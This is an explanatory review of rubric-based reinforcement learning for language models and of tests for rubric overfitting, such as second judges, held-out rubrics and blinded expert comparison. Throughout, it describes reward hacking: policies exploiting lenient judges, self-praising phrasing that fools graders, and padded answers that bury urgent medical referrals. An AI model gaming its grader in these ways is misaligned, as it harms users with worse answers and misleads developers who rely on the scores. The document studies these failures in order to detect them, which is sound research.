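# Held-Out Rubrics and Blinded Expert Comparison as Tests for Rubric Overfitting

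## How rubric rewards work and what overfitting to a rubric means

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can supply the score by checking the final number or running tests. Most of what people ask a model can't be checked this way. Advice about a symptom, for example, can be accurate but useless, and it often takes someone who knows the subject to tell. For tasks like this, developers increasingly use a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria for grading answers to one prompt or one kind of prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

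Some developers of large commercial models probably use rubric rewards. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point to rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers, but say that developers only partly document the practice.

When a rubric score is used as the reward, training pushes it up, and developers also read it as a sign of progress. But the policy (the language model in training) can raise the score either by writing better answers or by learning to satisfy the checklist without improving the answers. To tell these apart, a tester has to replace part of the grading with something that was not used to compute the reward, such as another judge, other criteria, or human experts who do not know which system wrote which answer.

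### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave an early statement of the method. Before training, a strong model reads each prompt together with a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items. It labels each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the labels translate into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training the policy writes 16 answers to the prompt. The judge, in their case OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4o-mini, then marks every criterion as met or not met for every answer, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer collects. (They also tried a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.)

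The policy does not normally see the rubric while it trains. It sees the prompt, and the scores shape it afterwards.

Some criteria describe faults, such as "gives a false dosage", and carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in a form that covers both kinds. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. Then

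$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The first sum gives credit for good properties that are present, and the second for faults that are absent. The division keeps $R$ between 0 and 1. A fault counts as "met" when the answer commits it, as the judge's instructions state. The formula allows negative weights, but every criterion in the data Mahmoud and colleagues used had a positive weight, so the second sum was empty for their data.

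Other papers use a different formula. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the weight of each fault and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. If a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −2, an empty answer commits no fault, so it earns 2/10 under the first formula and 0 under the second. For any one prompt, the two scales differ only by a shift and a constant factor, and the usual training algorithm removes both.

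That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. It takes the rewards of all the answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The update then makes answers with a positive $A_j$ (the "advantage") more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

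Only differences within the group therefore affect the update. If all 16 answers meet a criterion, or all 16 miss it, that criterion has no effect, however large its weight.

### An invented example

Suppose a user writes: "My chest has felt tight for half an hour and my left arm aches. What could this be?" The prompt, rubric and answers in this example are invented. The rubric has five criteria whose weights add up to 16.

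| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 5 | met | not met |
| Lists common causes of chest pain | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how heart pain differs from muscle pain or reflux | 3 | not met | met |
| Describes the tests a doctor may order | 3 | not met | met |
| Suggests habits that lower the risk of heart disease | 2 | not met | met |
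| Score | 16 | 5/16 = 0.31 | 11/16 = 0.69 |

The two-sentence answer might save the user's life, while the long essay is accurate but leaves the user at home. If half the answers in the group are like the short one and half are like the long one, the mean reward is 0.50. The short answers then get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1, so training moves the policy toward the long answers.

An answer that met all five criteria would score 1.00, so the top of the scale is in the right place, and the policy might learn to write that answer. But GRPO can only favour answers that the policy produces, and if none of the 16 advises the user to call for help, the most heavily weighted criterion has no effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also argues that a weighted sum favours easy criteria, because each criterion adds a fixed number of points however hard it is to satisfy. A sound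 decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that the policy may lack, while a general health reminder is easy to add. A policy that maximises expected reward will collect the easy points first, and enough of them can make up for missing the most important criterion. The paper also shows a milder, real case in which a trained policy does advise the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters of other material.

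### What counts as overfitting

Rubric overfitting is a rise in the training score that comes from targeting the criteria or the judge, without a matching rise in answer quality. The training score is the rubric score from the same judge and rubric that supply the reward. Most papers use the terms reward hacking or over-optimisation. The concern predates rubric rewards. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how a learned "proxy" reward diverges from a "gold" one during training.

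A policy that overfits a rubric has fitted too closely to a way of grading, so it may score just as well on new prompts as on its training prompts. An overfitted classifier, by contrast, does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In Shan and Shao's Bayesian description, many different rubrics could reasonably express what makes an answer good, and the policy overfits to the one used in training.

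Real improvement and overfitting can also happen in the same run, even in the same answer. The rise in the training score is the sum of the two and does not show how much each contributed. A rising score is expected whether the policy is improving or overfitting, so it does not show whether the policy improved. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, but they call the rise guaranteed, which is too strong because training can stall.

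Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of the problem, and the separation matters for everything that follows.

The first problem is judge error, where the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. Suppose the long chest-pain answer ends with "see a doctor if the pain persists", and a careless judge accepts this as telling the user to call emergency services now. The score rises from 0.69 to 1.00, but the advice is still dangerous. Rezaei and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which policies learned to praise their own answers. The policies would introduce their advice as "the most relevant", and the judge would often mark it as relevant. Occasional errors like this would do little harm in an ordinary evaluation. In training, however, the policy produces thousands of answers and GRPO reinforces the ones the judge overrates, so the policy can learn to exploit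 a small but consistent weakness. To track this, Mahmoud and colleagues define an "exploitation rate", the weighted share of newly credited criteria that a set of stronger judges unanimously rejects.

An incomplete rubric leaves out something that matters, so a worse answer can get a high score even when the grading is correct. Rezaei and colleagues give an example from chemistry. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this. One adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, and a better judge would still score them the same because the rubric has no criterion that separates them.

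They also put the idea in mathematical form. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, some of them in the rubric and some not. Write $g_U$ for the update direction that the full list would give, $g_R$ for the one that the rubric gives, and $w_I$ for the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\;\le\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}$$

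where the square root measures how sharply the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. The more weight the rubric leaves out, the further training can head in the wrong direction. This is only an upper limit. If good answers tend to meet the missing criteria anyway, the harm may be slight.

No rubric can be complete in this sense, and its gaps are unlikely to be random. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list the facts and warnings an answer should include, but can hardly list every way it might mislead, ramble or claim too much. The reward therefore gives a policy much more incentive to add material than to leave it out.

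In the chest-pain example, the judge made no mistake, and the rubric includes the vital criterion and gives it the highest weight. But the rubric doesn't state that the other four criteria are worth little without that one. The simplest classification is to call the rubric incomplete, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats the adding of points as a separate cause from missing criteria. The classification affects the repair, because adding more criteria would not help here and could easily hurt. Each new item worth a point or two would give an answer another way to regain the points it lost by omitting the emergency call.

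### Why new prompts are not enough

The standard guard against overfitting in machine learning is to test the model on examples it did not train on. With rubrics, testing on new prompts rules out the possibility that the policy has merely memorised good answers to particular prompts, but not rubric overfitting, because the same judge using the same kind of rubric rewards the same habits it rewarded in training.

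If the model that wrote the chest-pain rubric also writes one for a new question about a sudden, severe headache, the new rubric will probably have the same structure, with one urgent instruction and several explanations. The essay that skips the instruction would then get the higher score again, and the tester would record a success on unseen data.

Generic criteria make overfitting worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Dropout* that items such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur across the prompts of a training set. A policy can earn credit for "well-organized" on all of these prompts by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Because this shortcut doesn't depend on the prompt, testing the policy on new prompts cannot expose it.

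*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for rubric grading, gives an example of such a check. Its experiment used 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria and kept a fifth of them for validation. The judge that supplied the reward also graded the validation answers. The validation prompts were also used to choose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from one point in training), which weakens the check further because the choice favours a high score. A different model then graded fresh answers from the base model (the policy before rubric training) and the chosen checkpoint. This partly tests the grading as well as the policy.

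### The tests in order of independence

The tests below are ordered from the one that shares the most with the reward to the one that shares the least, but later tests are not better for every purpose. When only the judge changes, any change in an answer's score must come from disagreement between the judges, so the cause is easy to identify. Human experts come much closer to measuring what people care about, which is whether the answers got better, but their time is expensive, and a preference without reasons doesn't distinguish judge error from a gap in the rubric.

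1. **New prompts.** The policy answers questions that were not in its training data, while the judge and the method of writing rubrics stay as they were.
2. **New judge.** A different judge, or better a reference panel of stronger judges from several model families that never supply reward, grades the same answers on the same rubric, so every omission and every weight in that rubric remains.
3. **New criteria.** A held-out rubric, whose criteria never contributed to the reward, replaces the training rubric, but the checklist format stays and so may the judge, and unless other people or another model wrote the new rubric, it may well have the old one's blind spots.
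4. **No criteria.** A judge compares two answers without seeing the training rubric, which removes the checklist but keeps a language model as the judge, possibly with the same weakness for long or confident answers.
5. **Human experts.** Qualified people compare the answers without knowing which system wrote which, and what remains in common with training is the type of prompt and any taste that experts happen to share with the judge.

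A tester can run any of these tests once, on the finished model, or repeat them on a series of checkpoints. Repeating them takes more work, but it can show roughly when the training score and the independent judgment began to diverge, and so which earlier checkpoint might have been better to keep.

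## Grading the same answers on the same rubric with a different judge

The simplest check for judge error is to save the policy's answers and have another judge grade them. The prompts, answers, criteria and weights stay the same. So should the grading instructions, because new wording can change a verdict as easily as a new model can. When every weight is positive, the two scores for one answer differ by

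$$R_{\text{train}}-R_{\text{ref}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(g_k^{\text{train}}-g_k^{\text{ref}})}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $g_k^{\text{train}}$ is the training judge's verdict on criterion $k$ and $g_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the other judge's. Only the criteria on which the judges disagree contribute. In the chest-pain example, a judge that rejected "see a doctor if the pain persists" would score the long answer 5/16, or 0.31, lower than the careless judge that accepted it.

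A gap like this on one set of answers does not show overfitting, because the training judge may be lenient and overrate the base model's answers too. The tester has to grade answers from before and after training with both judges and compare the gains. For example, the training judge's average might rise from 0.40 to 0.70 while the other judge's rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Leniency explains the initial gap of 0.10, but the other judge confirms only 0.05 of the 0.30 gain, so the gap widened by 0.25 during training.

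Averages can also hide disagreement between judges. If each judge credits a criterion that the other doesn't, and the two criteria have equal weight, the differences cancel in the average. The individual verdicts are therefore worth comparing too.

### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used this design for their main experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions with prompt-specific rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. In each field they trained the model twice with identical settings, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same instructions as the training judge.

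To pick the two training judges, they had several candidates grade the base model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field and compared the verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that agreed on 92% in both fields but costs considerably more to run.

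The direction of the errors matters too. In science, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority refused on 19.8% of all criteria, and refused credit that the majority gave on only 4.4%. A policy can raise its score by exploiting undeserved credit, so it has more to exploit when the judge's errors are mostly lenient than when the same number of errors are mostly strict.

### The exploitation rate

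To see what training was adding, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on a fixed set of 300 test prompts per field. They calculated the exploitation rate at each checkpoint as follows:

1. Find the newly credited criteria. These are the ones that the training judge marks as met now but marked as not met at the previous checkpoint.
2. Among them, find the criteria that all three panel members mark as not met.
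3. Divide the total weight of the rejected criteria by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

In symbols, let $N_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and let $J_k$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Summing over all the criteria of all the test prompts,

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight. The rate is 39% if the panel unanimously rejects 78 of them and 65% if it unanimously rejects 130. When weights differ, heavier criteria count for more. For example, if the only new credits are a 5-point criterion that the panel rejects and a 3-point criterion that it accepts, the rate is 5/8, or about 63%.

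The table gives results for the four runs. The middle columns describe the judge's verdicts on the base model's answers, and the last column covers the training run.

| Field and training judge | Agreement with panel majority | Credits against panel majority, share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
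| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The panel's score went from 0.25 to a high of 0.38 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.36 in science. Under the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score stayed close together throughout. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same difference between the two medical runs.

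The exploitation rate covers only the credits that are new since the last checkpoint, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the training score is false. Some new credits also arise by chance, because the policy writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint and a judge's verdicts vary even on the same answer. Suppose the answers meet 300 of 1,000 equally weighted criteria and do not change between checkpoints, but the judge gets a random 5% of its verdicts wrong each time. The judge would newly credit about 33 criteria that the answers miss and about 14 that they meet, so even a perfect panel would report an exploitation rate of 70% for a policy that has learned nothing.

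Random errors could also raise the exploitation rate late in training, when the policy earns fewer real credits and errors make up a larger share. But random errors would leave the average training score flat, and the weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had stopped. The growing gap between the two scores is therefore stronger evidence of overfitting to the judge. The exploitation rate is most useful for finding which credits are responsible, and its trend is more informative than its level.

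Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. These policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. They did not repeat the science runs or the strong-judge runs at these sizes. They also trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the curves would change with a different random seed.

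### What the weak judge got wrong

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. For each one, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and write one sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. They grouped these sentences into three types of failure.

One criterion from their data can illustrate all three. To meet it, an answer must state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented.

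- **Partial satisfaction (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass and stops there. The judge accepts one part of a requirement that has two. Nearly all the cases of this type were missing one of several required elements, and only a few were lists that fell short of a required number.
- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy because the blood is diluted. The judge infers the claim about plasma and red cells, which the answer never makes.
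- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that a pregnant woman's blood volume goes up. This is on the right topic, and the judge accepts it in place of the specific claim.

None of these answers is dangerous or even false, but the judge's arguably generous grading makes points easier to earn. This would do little harm if it applied equally to all answers. However, a policy can get credit for mentioning a topic without committing to a claim about it, and GRPO will not reinforce the complete statement over the mention if both earn the same reward.

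GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same under both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. That seems plausible, although the same models sorted all the cases into broad categories, which may have reduced some differences. Since partial satisfaction accounts for a large share of the cases, splitting compound criteria into separate ones before training might be an easy fix. Telling the judge to require every part, as the grading instructions already did, was evidently not enough.

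### How good is the panel?

When a training judge and a panel disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the judges with human experts, who had labelled about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. The paper reports each judge's macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines how often a judge is right when it gives a certain verdict with the share of the experts' cases of that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

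The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders on comparable benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members.

So the panel has a modest but measurable advantage over the weak judge and none over the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When GPT-OSS-120B credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, the expert labels give no general reason to trust the panel's individual members over it. The 15–28% exploitation rates in the strong-judge runs may therefore include many cases in which the training judge was right.

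The experts also labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on different prompts and rubrics from those in the experiment. Nobody had trained those models against these judges. A policy that has learned to mention topics without making claims may produce answers that are harder for both the panel and the training judge to grade.

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of training because it uses answers that a policy wrote during rubric training on PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks with expert-written rubrics. Two experts labelled each criterion, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the final labels on 72% of the criteria, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 agreed on 82–83%. A panel of the newest models would therefore have a clear advantage over GPT-OSS-120B in these fields, but those models would still be wrong on about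 one criterion in six.

Mahmoud and colleagues reduce the effect of panel errors by counting only unanimous rejections. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria, and all three panel members reject six of them while two members reject another two, six count toward the exploitation rate. Under a majority vote, eight would count. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a criterion is left out of the count whenever even one panel member agrees with the training judge.

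This is right as long as the unanimous rejections are correct. But the unanimous verdict scored 80.5 and 80.3 against the expert labels, no better than the best single members. If the panel's errors were independent, three judges would rarely make the same one, so the members probably share many errors. Their 95–97% agreement with one another on the base model's answers also suggests this. If all three read a criterion more strictly than an expert would, they can all wrongly reject the same answer. It is therefore safer to call the rates conservative than to treat them as a strict minimum.

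### Checks in other studies

Few developers run three expensive models on every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues derive a cheaper signal from the policy's own probabilities, and other studies use a second judge at the end.

The training run in *Autorubric* used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On the 81 validation prompts, that judge's average score rose from 0.756 for the base model to 0.795 for the chosen checkpoint, a gain of 0.039. Under GPT-5.4-mini the gain was 0.023, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). However, GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, and *Autorubric* warns that the check therefore can't separate the effect of the judge from variation between samples. This means the check can't show that the missing two-fifths of the gain came from targeting the judge. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints on these prompts probably inflated the original gain too, and the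 part due to luck would disappear with new answers under any judge. Re-grading the saved answers would have avoided both problems without extra work.

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same HealthBench answers from two models. One was an 8-billion-parameter medical model they had trained partly on rubric rewards, and the other was Qwen3-8B, the developer's own finished model of the same size.

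| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8B judge from training | 48.5 | 70.7 | +22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.9 | 67.2 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 41.8 | 65.1 | +23.3 |

Scores differ by up to 6.7 points from judge to judge, but the trained model's advantage varies by only 2 points. The advantage was not largest under the 8B judge, as it should have been if the model had learned to exploit that judge in particular.

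The three judges are not fully independent, however. Chen and colleagues trained the 8B judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts, so those two may share weaknesses, and GPT-5 Chat wrote the training rubrics. The grading also used HealthBench's rubrics instead of the ones used for the reward. The result shows that the benchmark gain doesn't depend on one judge, but not how much of the rise in the training score would hold up under another judge.

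Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the rubrics fixed and trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model separately with five different judges. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Surprisingly, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.322.

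This seems to conflict with the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, but GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, so its own policy may have had an advantage. To check for this, Liu and colleagues re-graded the saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different developer, and found similar rankings. A difference in method may explain more of the conflict. Liu and colleagues had judges read the whole rubric and give a single overall rating, whereas the judges in the other experiment gave a verdict on every criterion. A judge that is too lenient on individual criteria could still rate whole answers reasonably well.

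### How much one judge varies

Any comparison between judges also has to allow for how much each judge's scores vary when it grades the same answer again. *RAR²* measured this directly by having three judges each grade the same 100 PRBench answers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 76% of the answers the same total score in all four runs, Claude Opus 5 did so for 62%, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%. The standard deviation of an answer's score across the four runs averaged 1.5 points out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra, 3.1 for Claude Opus 5, and 5.4 for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

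A five-point difference on a single answer may therefore be random error. If the random errors on different answers are independent, averaging over 100 answers divides them by ten, so even DeepSeek's average should move by only about half a point between runs. Averaging does not remove the differences between the judges. GPT-6 Astra gave the 100 answers an average score of 26.9 and DeepSeek gave them 30.4, and grading more answers would only measure that gap more precisely.

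Setting the judge to always pick its most probable output makes it more consistent, but it can still repeat the same mistake. In the same study, this setting lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with letting the judge reason at length. Grading each answer several times and averaging the verdicts takes more computation but avoids this loss of agreement.

### Evidence that the judge hardly matters

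In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) found that the choice of judge barely affected scores, which seems to undercut the case for regrading answers with a different judge. Lin had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, three times each. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones.

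Neither judge clearly favoured its own model family, either. GPT-5.6 Luna gave GPT answers an average of 0.874 and Claude answers 0.886, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave Claude answers 0.864 and GPT answers 0.861.

Lin found that the judges agreed largely because most of the questions came with an official answer. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer had no measurable effect. Removing both lowered the agreement between judges from 0.89 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Many of the tasks that developers train on with rubrics have no official answer, so re-grading with a different judge may still be worthwhile for those tasks.

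Judges using the same criteria do not always agree this closely. In a separate test in *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three AI research systems on 931 expert-written criteria and agreed on 78.5% of their verdicts. Claude gave OpenAI's system 0.62 and Gemini gave it 0.77, but their scores for xAI's system differed by only 0.04. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order.

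The bigger difference is that nobody had trained Lin's models against any of the judges. The 0.2% is the variance from some judges being more generous than others across all answers. A further 4.3% came from the combination of judge and answer, where a judge rates particular answers higher or lower than the other judges do. A policy can exploit this second part, which may be much larger for answers from a policy trained against one of the judges. Lin's results are good evidence that a cheap judge can compare ordinary models when there is an answer key, but they do not show that the judge that supplied the reward can still grade the policy fairly after training.

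### What a second judge cannot find

A second judge uses the same criteria as the first, so it cannot reveal an incomplete rubric. Close agreement between a training judge and a panel is therefore evidence only against judge error. In the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B, for example, the panel of three models confirmed most of the rise in the training score, but when the same models compared answers without a rubric, they usually preferred the base model's.

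## Grading with unseen and independently written rubrics

To find out what a rubric leaves out, a tester needs criteria from another source. As with a second judge, the tester compares the policy's gain on a held-out rubric with its gain in training score. A policy that has improved in general should also do better on criteria it was never rewarded for meeting. If it has only learned to score well on the training rubric, its held-out score may stay flat or fall.

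The value of the result depends on who wrote the held-out criteria, and why.

### Ways to hold criteria out

The most lenient design is to split one rubric at random, for example using fifteen of its twenty criteria for the reward and holding out the other five for testing. Nobody has to write new criteria, and the two parts match in style and difficulty.

The chest-pain example shows why this is a weak test. Suppose the tester holds out "describes the tests a doctor may order". The long answer meets it and the short one doesn't, so the held-out criterion favours the same dangerous answer as the rest of the rubric. The test exposes the problem only if the emergency criterion is held out, which happens 20% of the time when one of five criteria is chosen at random. Even then the result is hard to interpret, because removing that criterion from the reward removes the main incentive to mention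 emergency services. The criteria also have to be split before training starts, so this method can't test a finished policy.

Random splits also leak, because when each prompt has its own rubric, a criterion such as "uses clear language" may be held out for one prompt and rewarded on many others. A split by theme prevents this by holding out every criterion on one subject, such as urgency or tone, across all prompts. It shows whether responses improved on that one theme without being rewarded for it.

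Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained several story-writing models for 200 steps, each rewarded on a single criterion such as plot coherence. This is close to an extreme split of a rubric. On average, the models kept improving on the rewarded criterion, while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. The experiment doesn't show how well splitting a full rubric would work, because overall quality is not the same as the rest of a rubric.

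Criteria written by one person also share blind spots, which splitting the rubric cannot remove. A rubric writer usually starts from an idea of a good answer and lists its parts, so anything missing from that idea is missing from every criterion. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A writer who takes the request at face value will reward beginner vocabulary lists. One criterion might ask for common verbs and another for everyday phrases, so an answer full of such lists would do well on both halves of any split. Model-written rubrics have the same problem when all the criteria come from one reference answer, as in the method of Gunjal and colleagues.

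An independently written rubric is a stricter test because a second author may understand the request differently. The second author should not see the training rubric or the reference answer behind it, since two language models working from the same reference answer will probably list the same facts. It is also better if the second author does not see the trained policy's answers. Criteria that target faults already noticed are useful for diagnosis but give a biased estimate of how common those faults are.

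The strictest design uses a rubric that practitioners wrote for a purpose other than training. The purpose matters because people who write criteria for a reward want ones that a judge can check reliably. At Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, whoever writes a criterion grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. In one case, the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration in a poem that was supposed to avoid it, so the writer had to define alliteration more precisely. These checks are sensible because a policy can exploit a criterion that the judge grades badly. But some qualities, such as knowing what to leave out, are hard to turn into criteria that pass these checks, and may never make it into a training rubric. Physicians deciding what a safe reply to a patient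 must do have less reason to avoid such qualities.

Education researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. When officials judge schools by a test, teachers learn which topics and question formats recur and spend more class time on them, so scores can rise faster than pupils' knowledge. Researchers check for this with an audit test, which covers the same subject but has no consequences for the school. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress often serves this purpose. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed building audit questions into the main test itself. If scores rise much less on the audit questions than on the others, this suggests that coaching has inflated the main score. The audit questions must cover what pupils should have learned but avoid the patterns teachers could predict,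 because otherwise they would reward the same coaching.

### A gain on one unseen rubric and a loss on another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the clearest evidence that the source of the criteria matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the training judge. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no role in the reward, to grade answers to HealthBench prompts on two scales.

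- **Coverage** is the score on HealthBench's example-specific criteria, which apply to one conversation each.
- **Appropriateness** is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria. There are 34 of these, and about two apply to each prompt. They ask whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

Both scales use the same scoring formula as Rezaei and colleagues, averaged over prompts and multiplied by 100.

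After training, coverage had risen from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", for example, the trained policy produced a reply of about 10,900 characters that failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

The paper treats coverage as the quantity that training optimises and calls only the consensus criteria held out. But physicians wrote both sets of HealthBench criteria, and neither contributed to the reward, which came from RubricHub's rubrics. The example-specific criteria resemble those training rubrics, which are long lists of things to include, while the consensus criteria are mostly about judgment. A tester who used only the example-specific criteria would therefore have seen a gain on unseen, physician-written criteria and might reasonably have concluded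 that the policy had improved.

The result held across three training runs with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. Appropriateness ended at 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Training on this collection does not always lower appropriateness, though. It rose to 66.3 when the researchers fine-tuned the 4B model on sample answers from RubricHub instead of using the rubrics as a reward.

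The size of the loss does depend on the judge:

| Judge | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 to 32.1 (+5.5) | 54.1 to 26.0 (−28.1) |
| Doubao-lite, from the training judge's family | 38.1 to 55.8 (+17.7) | 78.0 to 69.8 (−8.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not reported | 33.7 to 14.4 (−19.3) |

Doubao-lite's grades showed a gain three times as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and a loss less than a third as large. In the individual verdicts, the difference comes from consensus criteria that Doubao-lite credited and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as not met. These made up 27.5% of all consensus criteria before training and 44% to 46% after, depending on the seed. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that this family of judges overrates. A tester should therefore change the judge along with the criteria, because grading a held-out rubric with a judge from the same family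 as the training judge can miss most of the loss.

To check DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reliability as a judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with physicians' labels on 29,511 pairs, each made up of an answer and a consensus criterion. Its balanced F1 (macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.62, while the average physician scored 0.65 against the other physicians and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. The judge therefore agrees with physicians nearly as much as they agree with one another, though physicians themselves often disagree about these criteria. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57, which is a concern because the trained policy's answers are about four times as long as the base model's. However, random errors would not produce a fall this large, and scores from judges in three model families all showed a loss. A shared bias against long answers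 could still exaggerate the loss. Having physicians grade the trained policy's own answers on the same criteria would settle this.

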